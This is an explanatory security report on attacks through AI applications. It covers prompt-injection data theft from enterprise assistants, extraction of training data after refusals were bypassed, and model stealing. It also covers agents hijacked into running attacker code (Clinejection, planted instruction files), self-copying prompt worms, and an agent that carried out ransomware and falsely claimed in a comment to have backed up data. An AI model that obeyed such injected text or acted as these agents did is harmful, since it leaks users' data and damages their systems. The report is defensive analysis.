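Noma also found GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise. An attacker could, for example, share a document about budgets and wait for an employee to search for budgets. The employee would get a normal answer while Gemini sent emails, calendar entries or company documents to the attacker. Google fixed the flaw and confirmed the account to SecurityWeek (*Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*). OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) reports no actual harm.

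Atlassian makes the project tracker Jira and the document system Confluence, and its assistant Rovo can search both. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates that an attacker can steal Jira tickets and Confluence documents by hiding instructions in a file that the victim uploads. The data left through Rovo's tool for opening web pages, which would open an address that the model had made up. Switching off web search for the whole organisation did not prevent the theft, because that setting did not disable the tool. Atlassian had not fixed the flaw when PromptArmor published its findings, more than two months after reporting it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that Atlassian fixed a different flaw, RovoBlast, in August 2026. That attack required the victim to follow one crafted link.

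In another demonstration, researchers at Adversa AI put encrypted instructions on a web page to attack Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it ran a short program to decrypt the instructions, then treated the result as trustworthy because it came from its own tool. Grok sent out the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and questions, according to Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) refers to "chat histories", but Gridinsoft limits the leak to the current conversation. xAI had known about the problem since June, and Grok was still leaking data on 20 August, when Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

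Researchers, not criminals, carried out all of these attacks. Criminals did steal data in 2025 using access tokens taken from the chatbot Drift, but they did not need to deceive a model. No victims of such attacks are known, but companies could have lost data this way without noticing. PromptArmor found that a user who reopened the Rovo conversation saw the expected ticket updates and no trace of the theft. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT, sent the data from OpenAI's own servers.

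### Recovering training data from a model's answers

Besides data that it looks up, an assistant can leak text that its model learned in training. The model holds the training text only as a tendency to produce certain words after others, so there is no file to protect or record to delete.

The tendency has to be very strong before a passage comes out whole. The probability of an exact passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, the whole passage appears in 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of attempts. At 0.99 per token it appears in about 61%. Attackers can also ask repeatedly. If a passage appears with probability *q* each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent attempts is

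1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

so that even a passage with odds of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing within a thousand attempts. The attacker does need some way to recognise it among the other 999 answers.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave each of several commercial models the opening of a well-known book and had it continue for as long as it would. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, with no attempt to get around their safety training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced about 96% once the researchers got past its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. These models date from 2025, and the figures reflect each company's safeguards more than how much its model had memorised.

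A customer's email is much harder to extract from a model than Harry Potter, which exists online in many copies and quotations. Models memorise text far more readily when it appears many times in their training data, and an attacker who doesn't know how an email begins can't easily prompt for the rest. The shop faces little risk of this kind as long as it only places customer records in the context window. The risk would grow if it trained its own model on old support emails, especially if it repeated the same few thousand emails several times in training. Unlike a database, which can check who is asking before it returns a record, a trained model has no access check for each thing it has learned, so the shop would do better to leave the emails out of the training data.

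### Document stores that several customers share

The shop probably doesn't run its own document search. It might rent one from a company that serves hundreds of shops and keeps all their documents in the same store. Software turns each passage into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and does the same with each question. The search then returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction, usually measured by

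cos(*q*, *d*) = *q·d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

where *q* is the vector for the question and *d* the vector for a passage. Nothing in this formula depends on who owns the passage. If an employee asks what discount wholesale buyers receive, the closest match could be a competitor's price list. The provider has to add a separate filter that restricts every search to one customer's documents.

Forgetting the filter is a fairly ordinary mistake, and web developers have made the equivalent one with databases for decades. It is harder to notice in an AI application because the model works the retrieved passage into a fluent answer. Even with no attacker involved, the shop might quote a competitor's discount without anyone realising where the number came from.

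In May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, released a server that let AI assistants read its customers' projects. In June it found a bug that could have exposed one organisation's data to users at another, and it took the server offline for nearly two weeks. About 1,000 customers were affected, though Asana knew of no deliberate misuse. The fault was in the connection between the assistants and Asana rather than in a store of embeddings. Separation between individual accounts can also fail. In September 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported such a flaw.

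Attackers can also steal embeddings directly. Embeddings look like meaningless lists of numbers, but they can reveal what the original documents said. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to translate vectors from an unknown embedding model into those of a familiar one, without any examples of the same text in both. From the translated vectors, they could recover sensitive details of the original documents, including emails. A backup of the embeddings therefore needs the same protection as the documents themselves.

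### Copying a model by asking it questions

A thief might also want the model itself. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, are a valuable trade secret. Copying the file that holds them would be conventional theft, but anyone who can buy access to the model can also learn about it from its answers.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of a commercial model exactly, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The last step of a language model multiplies an internal vector *h*, with *d* entries, by a large matrix *W* to give a score for every token in its vocabulary:

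*z* = *Wh*

The list *z* may have tens of thousands of entries, but it depends on only *d* numbers, so at most *d* such lists can be linearly independent. The researchers learned *d*, which the companies had kept secret, by collecting enough lists and counting the independent ones. They could then work out *W*, up to a change of coordinates. For two of OpenAI's smaller models, this cost less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The attack recovered only one of the model's many layers, which is not enough to run a chatbot.

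A rival company can use distillation to copy a model's behavior without copying its internal workings. The rival asks the model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling another company's model without permission breaks that supplier's terms of use.

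In February 2026 Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies had concentrated on Claude's strengths, such as coding and tool use. Researchers staged the attacks on Copilot and its competitors as demonstrations, whereas Anthropic says these attacks were real. But this is one company's account of its rivals, and Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in the matter. It is also debatable whether this is "theft", since AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

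Distillation is hard to stop because each question is legitimate on its own. Anthropic's figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could get through in a few weeks. A per-account usage limit low enough to stop the copying would also have inconvenienced paying customers, so a supplier has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts.

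## How do intruders move from one system to another through AI components?

EchoLeak could take only what one employee's assistant could read. To get anything else, an intruder has to move on to other systems. Suppose an intruder takes over the laptop of a packer in the shop's warehouse. The laptop has no customer records on it, but it has a saved password for the file server. On the file server, someone has left a backup script containing the password for the order database, which gives the intruder every customer's address.

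Conventional lateral movement relies on stolen credentials and on trust between machines. For example, a shop's order database might accept any request from the shop's web server without a password, because the administrators assumed that only their own software would run there. An intruder who controls the web server could then query the database too.

Companies that use many online services have to protect access tokens, which are credentials that let one program act in another on a user's behalf. Krebs on Security (2025) credits Joshua Wright, of the security firm Counter Hack, with the phrase "authorization sprawl" for attacks in which intruders use legitimate access tokens to move between office systems and cloud services. They often go unnoticed because they use only the access the real user already had. An AI agent is useful to them because it also has legitimate access, and they may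 be able to direct it just by sending it text.

### What an agent can reach

An agent often has access that nobody deliberately gave it. Goel calls this ambient authority, meaning the credentials, network connections and operating-system rights available where the agent runs. Suppose the shop's programmers use a coding agent on a server whose settings include the database password. Any command the agent runs can read that password, even though the programmers never listed the database among its tools.

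In Goel's tests, an unprotected agent accessed secrets in its environment in all ten runs. In another test, it followed instructions planted in the files it was working on in nine of ten runs. Goel designed these tests to provoke this behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

An agent can also gain power by starting other programs. Software companies use automated pipelines to test, build and publish their code, and these often hold passwords that the agent does not have. An agent confined to a closed environment may still be able to change a script that a pipeline later runs with those passwords. Goel calls pipelines a mechanism for "privilege amplification".

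He also warns about company-wide assistants that log in with one powerful account. An employee who cannot open a file may be able to get its contents from the assistant, and so may a thief who has stolen that employee's password. Giving the assistant a token with only the current user's permissions prevents this, but takes more work to administer.

Connected accounts create paths between otherwise unrelated services. Brodt and colleagues include a case called IdentityMesh, in which hostile text on GitHub reached Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Because the browser could also use the victim's Gmail, the attacker could steal email and send phishing messages. In another of their cases, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to operate smart-home devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom.

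Attackers can also leave text where a different system will read it. In a case called AgentFlayer, a programmer's coding assistant leaked credentials after reading hostile text in a Jira ticket. The same could happen at the shop if its support assistant filed a summary of each complaint among the internal documents. If a stranger's instructions survived the summary, they would look as if a colleague had written them.

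Agents also increasingly send messages to one another. To replace the broken lamp, the shop's assistant might write to an ordering agent at the lamp's manufacturer. If the message quotes the customer's email, the manufacturer's agent receives any instructions in that email as part of a message from the shop, which it may have good reason to trust. This resembles the old problem of trust between machines, except that the two machines belong to different companies.

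*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts such arrangements by who can set the rules. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. In all three settings, the shop can restrict its own assistant but cannot inspect or switch off the manufacturer's agent, so it should at least avoid forwarding customers' text when an order number is enough.

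### The seven stages of an attack

A kill chain lists the steps in an attack so that defenders can find places to interrupt it. The defence company Lockheed Martin published the best-known version in 2011. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues proposed a seven-stage kill chain for the malware-like prompt injections they call promptware. Each stage has an equivalent in conventional attacks.

| Stage | Conventional attack | Promptware |
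|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Use a stolen password or a software flaw to get in | Get hostile text into the model's context window |
| Privilege escalation | Turn an ordinary account into an administrator's | Get the model to do something it has been trained or told to refuse |
| Reconnaissance | Study the target, mostly before getting in | Have the model report which files and tools it can reach, after getting in |
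| Persistence | Install a program that survives a restart | Leave text in a document store or in the model's memory |
| Command and control | Have the installed program collect orders from a server | Have the model fetch new instructions from the internet |
| Lateral movement | Use stolen credentials and trust between machines | Use the agent's permissions, shared data and messages |
| Actions on objective | Steal, alter or encrypt data | Do the same with the application's own tools |

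Attackers can skip or combine stages, and Brodt and colleagues present the list as an aid to thinking rather than a strict classification.

Reconnaissance comes after entry because an attacker who plants text on a web page may not know which applications will read it. The text can contain instructions for whichever model reads it to explore the system and choose the next step, but this happened in only one of the paper's 36 cases. Most attackers had worked out their steps in advance for a particular product. The months of study behind EchoLeak were reconnaissance in the traditional sense. The kill chain leaves out such preparation, so the difference in order is partly a matter of definition.

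Privilege escalation also means something different in promptware, where it takes the form of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safety training or its developers' restrictions. A jailbreak makes the model less likely to refuse requests but does not give the application any new permissions. An attacker can skip this stage if the model would do what they want anyway. For example, a false complaint may be enough to get a refund from the shop's assistant.

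An attack can persist in two ways. Hostile text may sit in an email or document until a search retrieves it, as in EchoLeak, or it may enter the assistant's long-term memory, such as the "memories" in ChatGPT, which the application adds to later conversations whatever their subject. This second form guarantees that the model sees the text again, but not that the attack becomes active again, as Brodt and colleagues say it does, because the model may ignore the text. A false memory can also be awkward to remove. Wiping an infected laptop removes conventional malware from it, but the memory stays in the user's online account and is back as soon as they log in.

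Command and control requires persistence and an application that can fetch text from the internet. In October 2024 Rehberger demonstrated command and control by planting an entry in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check GitHub for new instructions. He could then change what the chatbot did without attacking it again. The only other case is Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft's Copilot that lasted one session. Several other attacks used a model only to get the attackers' program running, and ordinary malware carried out the remaining steps.

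### Counting the 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues applied the seven stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report in the abstract that at least 21 of these crossed four or more stages, and a count of the cases in the paper's main table gives 22. The introduction gives a lower figure, at least 15, which covers only the cases from 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
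|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

No case had more than five stages. Three cases from 2023 are a weak baseline for the steady growth in complexity that the paper describes. The share of cases with at least four stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the last period, a modest change for such small groups. The paper also uses a selection of prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, who have an incentive to publish attacks that go further than earlier ones.

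Four stages is also easier to reach than it sounds, because all but three of the cases include initial access, privilege escalation and an action on the objective, so most need only one more. In five cases, including EchoLeak, the extra stage is the weaker kind of persistence, where a hostile message or document stays in place until a search retrieves it, which is just how many indirect injections arrive. Without those five, the total would be 17.

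Lateral movement appears in 11 cases, none from 2023, three from 2024 and eight from the last period. Brodt and colleagues found that most work on defences has gone into keeping injections out and preventing jailbreaks. They list only three kinds of defence against lateral movement: limiting an agent's tools at each step, isolating sensitive data from the model, and detecting text that copies itself.

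### Clinejection

In February 2026 an unknown person published an altered version of Cline, a popular open-source coding assistant, in an attack that began with the title of a bug report.

Cline, an open-source project, lets anyone with a GitHub account report a problem by opening an issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the maintainers added an automated job on 21 December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. The job gave Claude the issue's title and allowed it to run commands, so a stranger could write instructions in a title that Claude might carry out.

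The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem and explained its consequences in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). The job had few permissions on GitHub and could not change Cline's code. But it shared a cache, which is a set of files saved so that automated jobs run faster, with another job that published a test version of Cline every night. A hostile program running in the first job could replace cached files, which the nightly job would then load and run. The nightly job held Cline's publishing credentials, which also worked for normal releases, so whoever stole them could send software to Cline's users.

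Only the first step involved a language model. A cache shared between a public-facing job and a release job is a conventional weakness, and so are credentials with more access than they need. The model mattered because it gave outsiders an easy way in. Khan points out that an attacker would previously have had to contribute code or compromise a maintainer in most cases. According to Cline, giving a model command access in such a job is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

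Khan tested the first step on his own copy of the project, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran his program every time. He reported the flaw privately on 1 January, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

Someone else had probably used the flaw before Khan published his article. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue that an unknown user had opened on Cline's real project on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published. The issue's title closely followed the text of Khan's tests, which he had run on a public copy of the project. Khan had also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. The evidence that this intruder stole the credentials through the triage agent is circumstantial, but the dates and the method fit.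 Khan's public test copy seems to have given the method away, but his article could not have led to the theft because it had not yet been published.

One of the stolen credentials was for npm, the public registry from which programmers download JavaScript software. While replacing its credentials on 9 February, Cline deleted the wrong one and left the stolen npm credential active. The next day, somebody wrote anonymously to Khan claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, an unknown party used the npm credential to publish the altered package.

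*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity detected the package at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. But it remained available for about eight hours, and programmers and automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity's figures in The Hacker News (2026). The number of people affected may be lower, since one company's build system can download the same package many times.

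There is good evidence that the package did no harm. Cline compared it with the previous version and found the program byte-for-byte identical. The only substantive addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Cline found no sign that anybody had taken user data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter proving a point, partly because the same account had been testing another company's automated jobs the day before.

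Nobody has confirmed who did it or why. Whoever held that credential could have published a program that stole passwords from every Cline user who installed it, but they didn't.

### Salesloft Drift

The August 2025 data theft through Drift affected far more companies than Clinejection and involved no prompt injection. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It sends the information it collects to other services, most often the sales database Salesforce, so its owner, Salesloft, held access tokens for its customers' accounts on those services.

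The Record reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code and studied the company's systems, then got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the access tokens. Google analyst Tyler McLellan told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

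*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud service keys that could get them into more systems. Customers sometimes type passwords into support requests, so a copy of the sales database contains those passwords too. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

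Besides affecting Salesforce, the attackers read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Krebs on Security, they had also stolen tokens for hundreds of other online services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the figure is often repeated without the word "potentially". The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed an impact, and Salesforce referred to a "small number" of customers. The true total is probably between 22 and 700, because some exposed companies lose no data and some that do lose data don't announce it.

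A model completely immune to prompt injection would not have stopped the attackers. They had valid tokens, which let them make requests as if they were Drift without talking to the chatbot. The same attack could have worked against a conventional program connected to as many services, such as a marketing tool. AI products add to this risk mainly because they are more useful when they can reach more of a company's data, so customers keep connecting them to more systems. If the shop buys such a product, it should ask what each token permits and how quickly it can revoke them all.

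### Prompts that copy themselves

A computer worm spreads from one machine to another by itself. The Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, and in March 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi named a new kind of attack after it. Nassi also co-authored the kill chain.

The worm Morris II was a piece of text in an email. As Brodt and colleagues describe it, the email was first stored in the mailbox of someone whose AI assistant searched old messages when drafting new ones. When a search retrieved the hostile email, its text led the model to copy it into the outgoing message, along with any private data the attacker wanted. That message was then stored in the recipient's mailbox, where the process could repeat. Researchers built the worm as a demonstration. It had five of the seven stages, while earlier attacks had no more than three.

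A conventional worm copies itself exactly, whereas a prompt depends on a model to repeat it. The model may refuse, or it may summarise the email and lose the instructions. The average number of new assistants that each infected assistant goes on to infect is roughly

*R* = *n* × *p* × *c*

where *n* is the number of new people it writes to, *p* the chance that a recipient's assistant later retrieves the message, and *c* the chance that the model then copies the instructions. Suppose *n* is 20, *p* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.3. Then *R* is 0.6, and an outbreak that starts with one assistant infects about 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 in total before it dies out. If *c* were 0.8, *R* would be 1.6 and the outbreak would grow until it ran short of new assistants. Making models more resistant can therefore stop a worm even if some attempts still succeed.

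Researchers have since removed several of the limits of Morris II. *Prompt Infection*, a study from October 2024, spread instructions directly between agents that exchange messages. In December 2025, Rehberger presented AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through shared code. *AgentWorm* (2026) needed only one message to infect an agent on a widely used framework. The worm altered the agent's configuration to survive restarts, then passed itself on to each new agent it encountered. The researchers tested it with five models on a controlled testbed. None of the framework's public configurations they examined had enabled the controls that would have stopped it from spreading this way.

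*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that crossed between different agent frameworks in three steps. It travelled in files that the agents kept between sessions, and the researchers designed its text to survive summarising and rewording. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a simpler method, which started with plain messages and repeatedly kept the versions that spread best from agent to agent. The researchers tried four harmful or annoying actions, including deleting a user's files. For each action, they found messages that spread it on both models they tested, without advanced injection techniques.

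OpenAI found the same weakness in its own models. On 25 September 2026, it disclosed that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had produced injections that agents copied into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, dates the discovery to June, during training meant to harden GPT-5.6. In the simplest example, an email got an assistant to reply in Spanish and include the whole original email, which would pass the instructions on to the next reader. In another, a false warning hidden in a dataset led the model to delete its own report and save a copy of the attack in a file.

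OpenAI saw no sign of such injections outside its training environments. It now includes self-copying attacks in the training of future models and expects those models to resist them better. That should lower *c*, though OpenAI is judging its own products, and attackers will look for wording that the training did not cover.

In October, *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also identified AI worms as a new threat. The term covers both self-copying prompts, which need AI applications to carry them, and ordinary malware that uses a model to help it spread. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a prototype of the second kind, which learns as it moves between computers. Such malware can threaten even companies that use no AI.

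A company can watch for self-copying prompts by comparing what an agent reads with what it sends, and holding any message that repeats a long passage. Brodt and colleagues consider this check easy to install but expect it to need frequent updates, because attackers will vary how the text copies itself. The check can also flag ordinary email replies, since many quote the message they answer. The shop could have its assistant leave the customer's original message out of replies, so that a reply repeating several lines of it would be unusual enough for an employee to check.

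## How can ransomware reach a company through its AI applications?

Ransomware criminals need to run a program that has permission to change valuable files on the victim's computers. They also need to give the victim a reason to pay. Usually they break in, spread to the important servers, delete any backups they can reach, and encrypt the files with a key that only they hold. Many groups also steal the data first and threaten to publish it, so even a company with good backups has a reason to pay.

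An AI application can let criminals run ransomware and give it the permission it needs to change files. They may exploit an ordinary software flaw in the platform the application runs on, write text that causes its agent to run code, or get it to load a malicious file, such as an extension or a downloaded model.

The shop's support assistant is a poor route for ransomware because it cannot run programs or change files. The coding agent that the shop's programmers use is a much better route, since it runs commands with a programmer's permissions. If the support assistant were also allowed to delete internal documents, an attacker could hold them for ransom without encrypting them, by having the assistant email them out and delete the originals, then offering to sell them back.

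### JadePuffer

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion attack that a language model carried out from start to finish. Clark (2026) calls the operator behind the attack JADEPUFFER.

The attack began on a server running Langflow, a popular open-source tool for building AI applications. One of Langflow's functions checks code that users submit, and it did not require a login, so anyone who could reach the server over the internet could run a program on it. Clark thinks attackers like such servers because companies often set them up quickly without network restrictions and leave credentials for models and cloud services on them.

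The attacker's agent sent more than 600 small programs during the operation. It first searched the Langflow server for credentials to AI models, cloud accounts, databases and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's own database, scanned the internal network, and got into a file store that still had its default password, where it found more credentials. It also set up a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every half hour.

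The real target was a separate server that ran a company's database and Nacos, a service that stores settings for other programs. The agent logged in as the database administrator, but Sysdig could not determine where it got the password. It then tried several ways into Nacos, including a login bypass known since 2021, and used its control of the database to create an administrator account. Its first login with that account failed. Thirty-one seconds later, it sent a program that deleted the account and recreated it correctly, and the next login worked.

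The agent encrypted all 1,342 settings in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and left a note demanding payment in bitcoin. It then deleted whole databases. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already backed the data up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this.

The extortion was badly botched. The agent's program made a random encryption key, displayed it once, and never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim cannot recover the settings even by paying. He may be a little too definite, because the agent was evidently reading its programs' output, and the operator's logs could therefore contain the key. The bitcoin address is a standard example in developers' documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark cannot tell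 whose wallet it is, so a victim might have paid someone unconnected with the attack.

### How much the agent did by itself

Clark bases his claim of autonomy partly on the many comments in the programs, which explained each step and why one database was a better target than another. People rarely write such comments in code they will use once, but models do by default. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the programs, though a person could still have asked for each one.

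The speed of the repairs is better evidence. A person could hardly have read the failed login, worked out the cause and written 15 lines of code in 31 seconds, and the agent made similarly specific corrections throughout the attack. It also acted on plain-language text it found, which a simple scanning program could not have understood. Clark describes this text as "planted", which suggests the Langflow server was a decoy for studying attackers, although he doesn't say so.

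None of this shows who planned the attack. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* reports that Clark later narrowed the claim in an interview. A human had chosen the victim and set up the servers, and the database credentials came from an earlier compromise. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) cites Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel, who also says a human still directs the model. Walton considers this operator distinctly unskilled, partly because of the lost key.

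The security firm Brandefense (2026) points out that the whole account comes from one vendor and that no government agency or other independent body has confirmed it. Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) calls the incident "one of the first documented cases", which is safer than calling it the first. On this evidence, a model probably carried out the technical steps with little help after a person had picked the target and supplied a password, which is a narrower claim than the headlines made.

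The attacker used conventional methods, and Clark writes that no single technique was new or sophisticated. The attack relied on an unpatched server, default passwords, and a database whose administrator could log in from the internet. The attacker did not have to deceive any of the victim's models. A company could have blocked the attack by patching Langflow, keeping the database off the internet, storing credentials elsewhere, and limiting which outside addresses its servers could contact.

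The operator soon returned to the same Langflow server with a better tool, called ENCFORGE. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that it targets about 180 file types, including those used for trained models, training data and embeddings. This time the encryption key was saved in a form the operator could unlock, so a company that paid might have recovered its files. ENCFORGE could not send data out, so the encrypted files were the operator's only leverage.

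Clark estimates that rebuilding a model that a company has adapted to its own needs costs $75,000 to $500,000, which could make a victim willing to pay the ransom. He says companies cannot restore encrypted models, but then discusses restoring them from backups. A finished model file doesn't change until somebody retrains it, so an offline copy is as good as the original. Training data and document stores change more often, so they need more frequent backups.

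### Agents that run an attacker's code

Patching would not protect a company whose coding agent runs a program by following instructions in a stranger's text. On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. When they asked the agents to review another party's open-source code, the agents ran malicious code on the user's machine. Companies are often advised to use agents for such reviews to find flaws before attackers do.

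The security firm Tenet tried a similar attack on real companies. Many companies use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their software, and Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed credentials for submitting these reports. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, Tenet submitted fake reports containing instructions disguised as the solution to the error. AI agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's harmless test program. This is more worrying than a laboratory result because the companies were using these agents for everyday work.

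Agents have also installed unknown software without any hostile instructions. Researchers found that some software vendors' documentation told readers to install packages whose names nobody had registered. A criminal could register such a name and publish malware under it. The researchers instead published a program that only reported where it was installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and reports from a few dozen other companies followed, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. Records of what started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026). A human programmer might make the same mistake by following the documentation, but an agent can make it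 many times a day with nobody watching.

Ransomware that got in through the shop's coding agent could encrypt the programmer's files and any shared folders the programmer can change. To reach the order database, it would still need a password or another way to spread.

### Instruction files, extensions and models

Coding agents look for a text file of instructions in the folder where they start. A programmer might use this file to explain how to test a project, and the agent follows it much as it would follow instructions typed by the programmer. This is reasonable as long as the programmer controls everything in the folder.

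In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious instruction file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained an instruction for the AI agent to install a package already known to be malicious. The company says its product stopped the installation before any code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a web page can save such a file without a click, but it could not establish that the attacker had used that method.

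Operating systems warn people before they open a downloaded program but not before they open a text file, because text did nothing by itself until agents started to follow instructions in it. For the attack to work, an employee still has to start an agent in the downloads folder, perhaps to tidy it up. Forever Security says about half of its customers run agents there, but in its summary for managers, "half" is the share of companies whose employees use such agents at all.

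*AGENTS.md in Downloads*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), reviews test results that are all Forever Security's own. The attacker's file got Codex to run the installation in more than 90% of attempts, though most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the malicious package. The file also changed the agent's configuration so that the attack would continue in later sessions in any folder. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, which got the agent to leak a login credential in about half of attempts. Because the tests differed, the two figures don't compare the agents fairly, although Forever Security says Claude was harder to fool.

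It is less clear what the package would have done on the customer's computer. David writes that the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows machines, but the instruction file used a feature of macOS. Forever Security also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since the agents behaved as designed. That seems too generous, because an agent could prompt the user to approve an instruction file before using it for the first time, as operating systems do with downloaded programs.

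An attacker who cannot plant an instruction file may be able to get an agent to alter the existing one. Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) produced 696 hostile variants of six bug reports from two open-source projects for *IssueTrojanBench*. Attacks aimed at the instruction file succeeded 79% of the time. After a successful attack, one hostile bug report could influence everything the agent later did in that project.

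Some files can run code without a model having to follow any instructions, because code editors can run tasks listed in a project's settings when someone opens the folder. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file, presented as part of a coding challenge, that was built to download and run an attacker's program. Security products failed to detect the file for several days, and Google linked it to an attacker it was already tracking.

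Extensions are riskier still, because users install them on purpose. Trent (2026), in *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain*, describes a fake Claude Code extension that appeared briefly in the Cursor editor's marketplace in late October and left a backdoor on programmers' computers. Agents may also help distribute such software. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reports tests by the browser company Island in which Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT, without being given a link, all found malicious projects posing as add-ons for agents.

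A downloaded model can also contain a conventional program. Many older models are stored as pickle files, a Python format that can include instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Python carries out these instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can add malicious code that runs before anyone has asked the model a question. The model that Semgrep poisoned, by contrast, did its damage through the code it wrote for users. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of them, so loading such a file should not run any code. However, a model in this format can still have been poisoned during training, and it may come with separate programs that the user has to trust.

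### Aurora's use of Cursor Agent

In August 2026, news reports described a ransomware group called Aurora that used Cursor Agent, the AI agent in the Cursor code editor. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) says the group used the agent against ten targets after giving it credentials or existing access. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) reports that seven companies were breached, including a Belgian chemical manufacturer.

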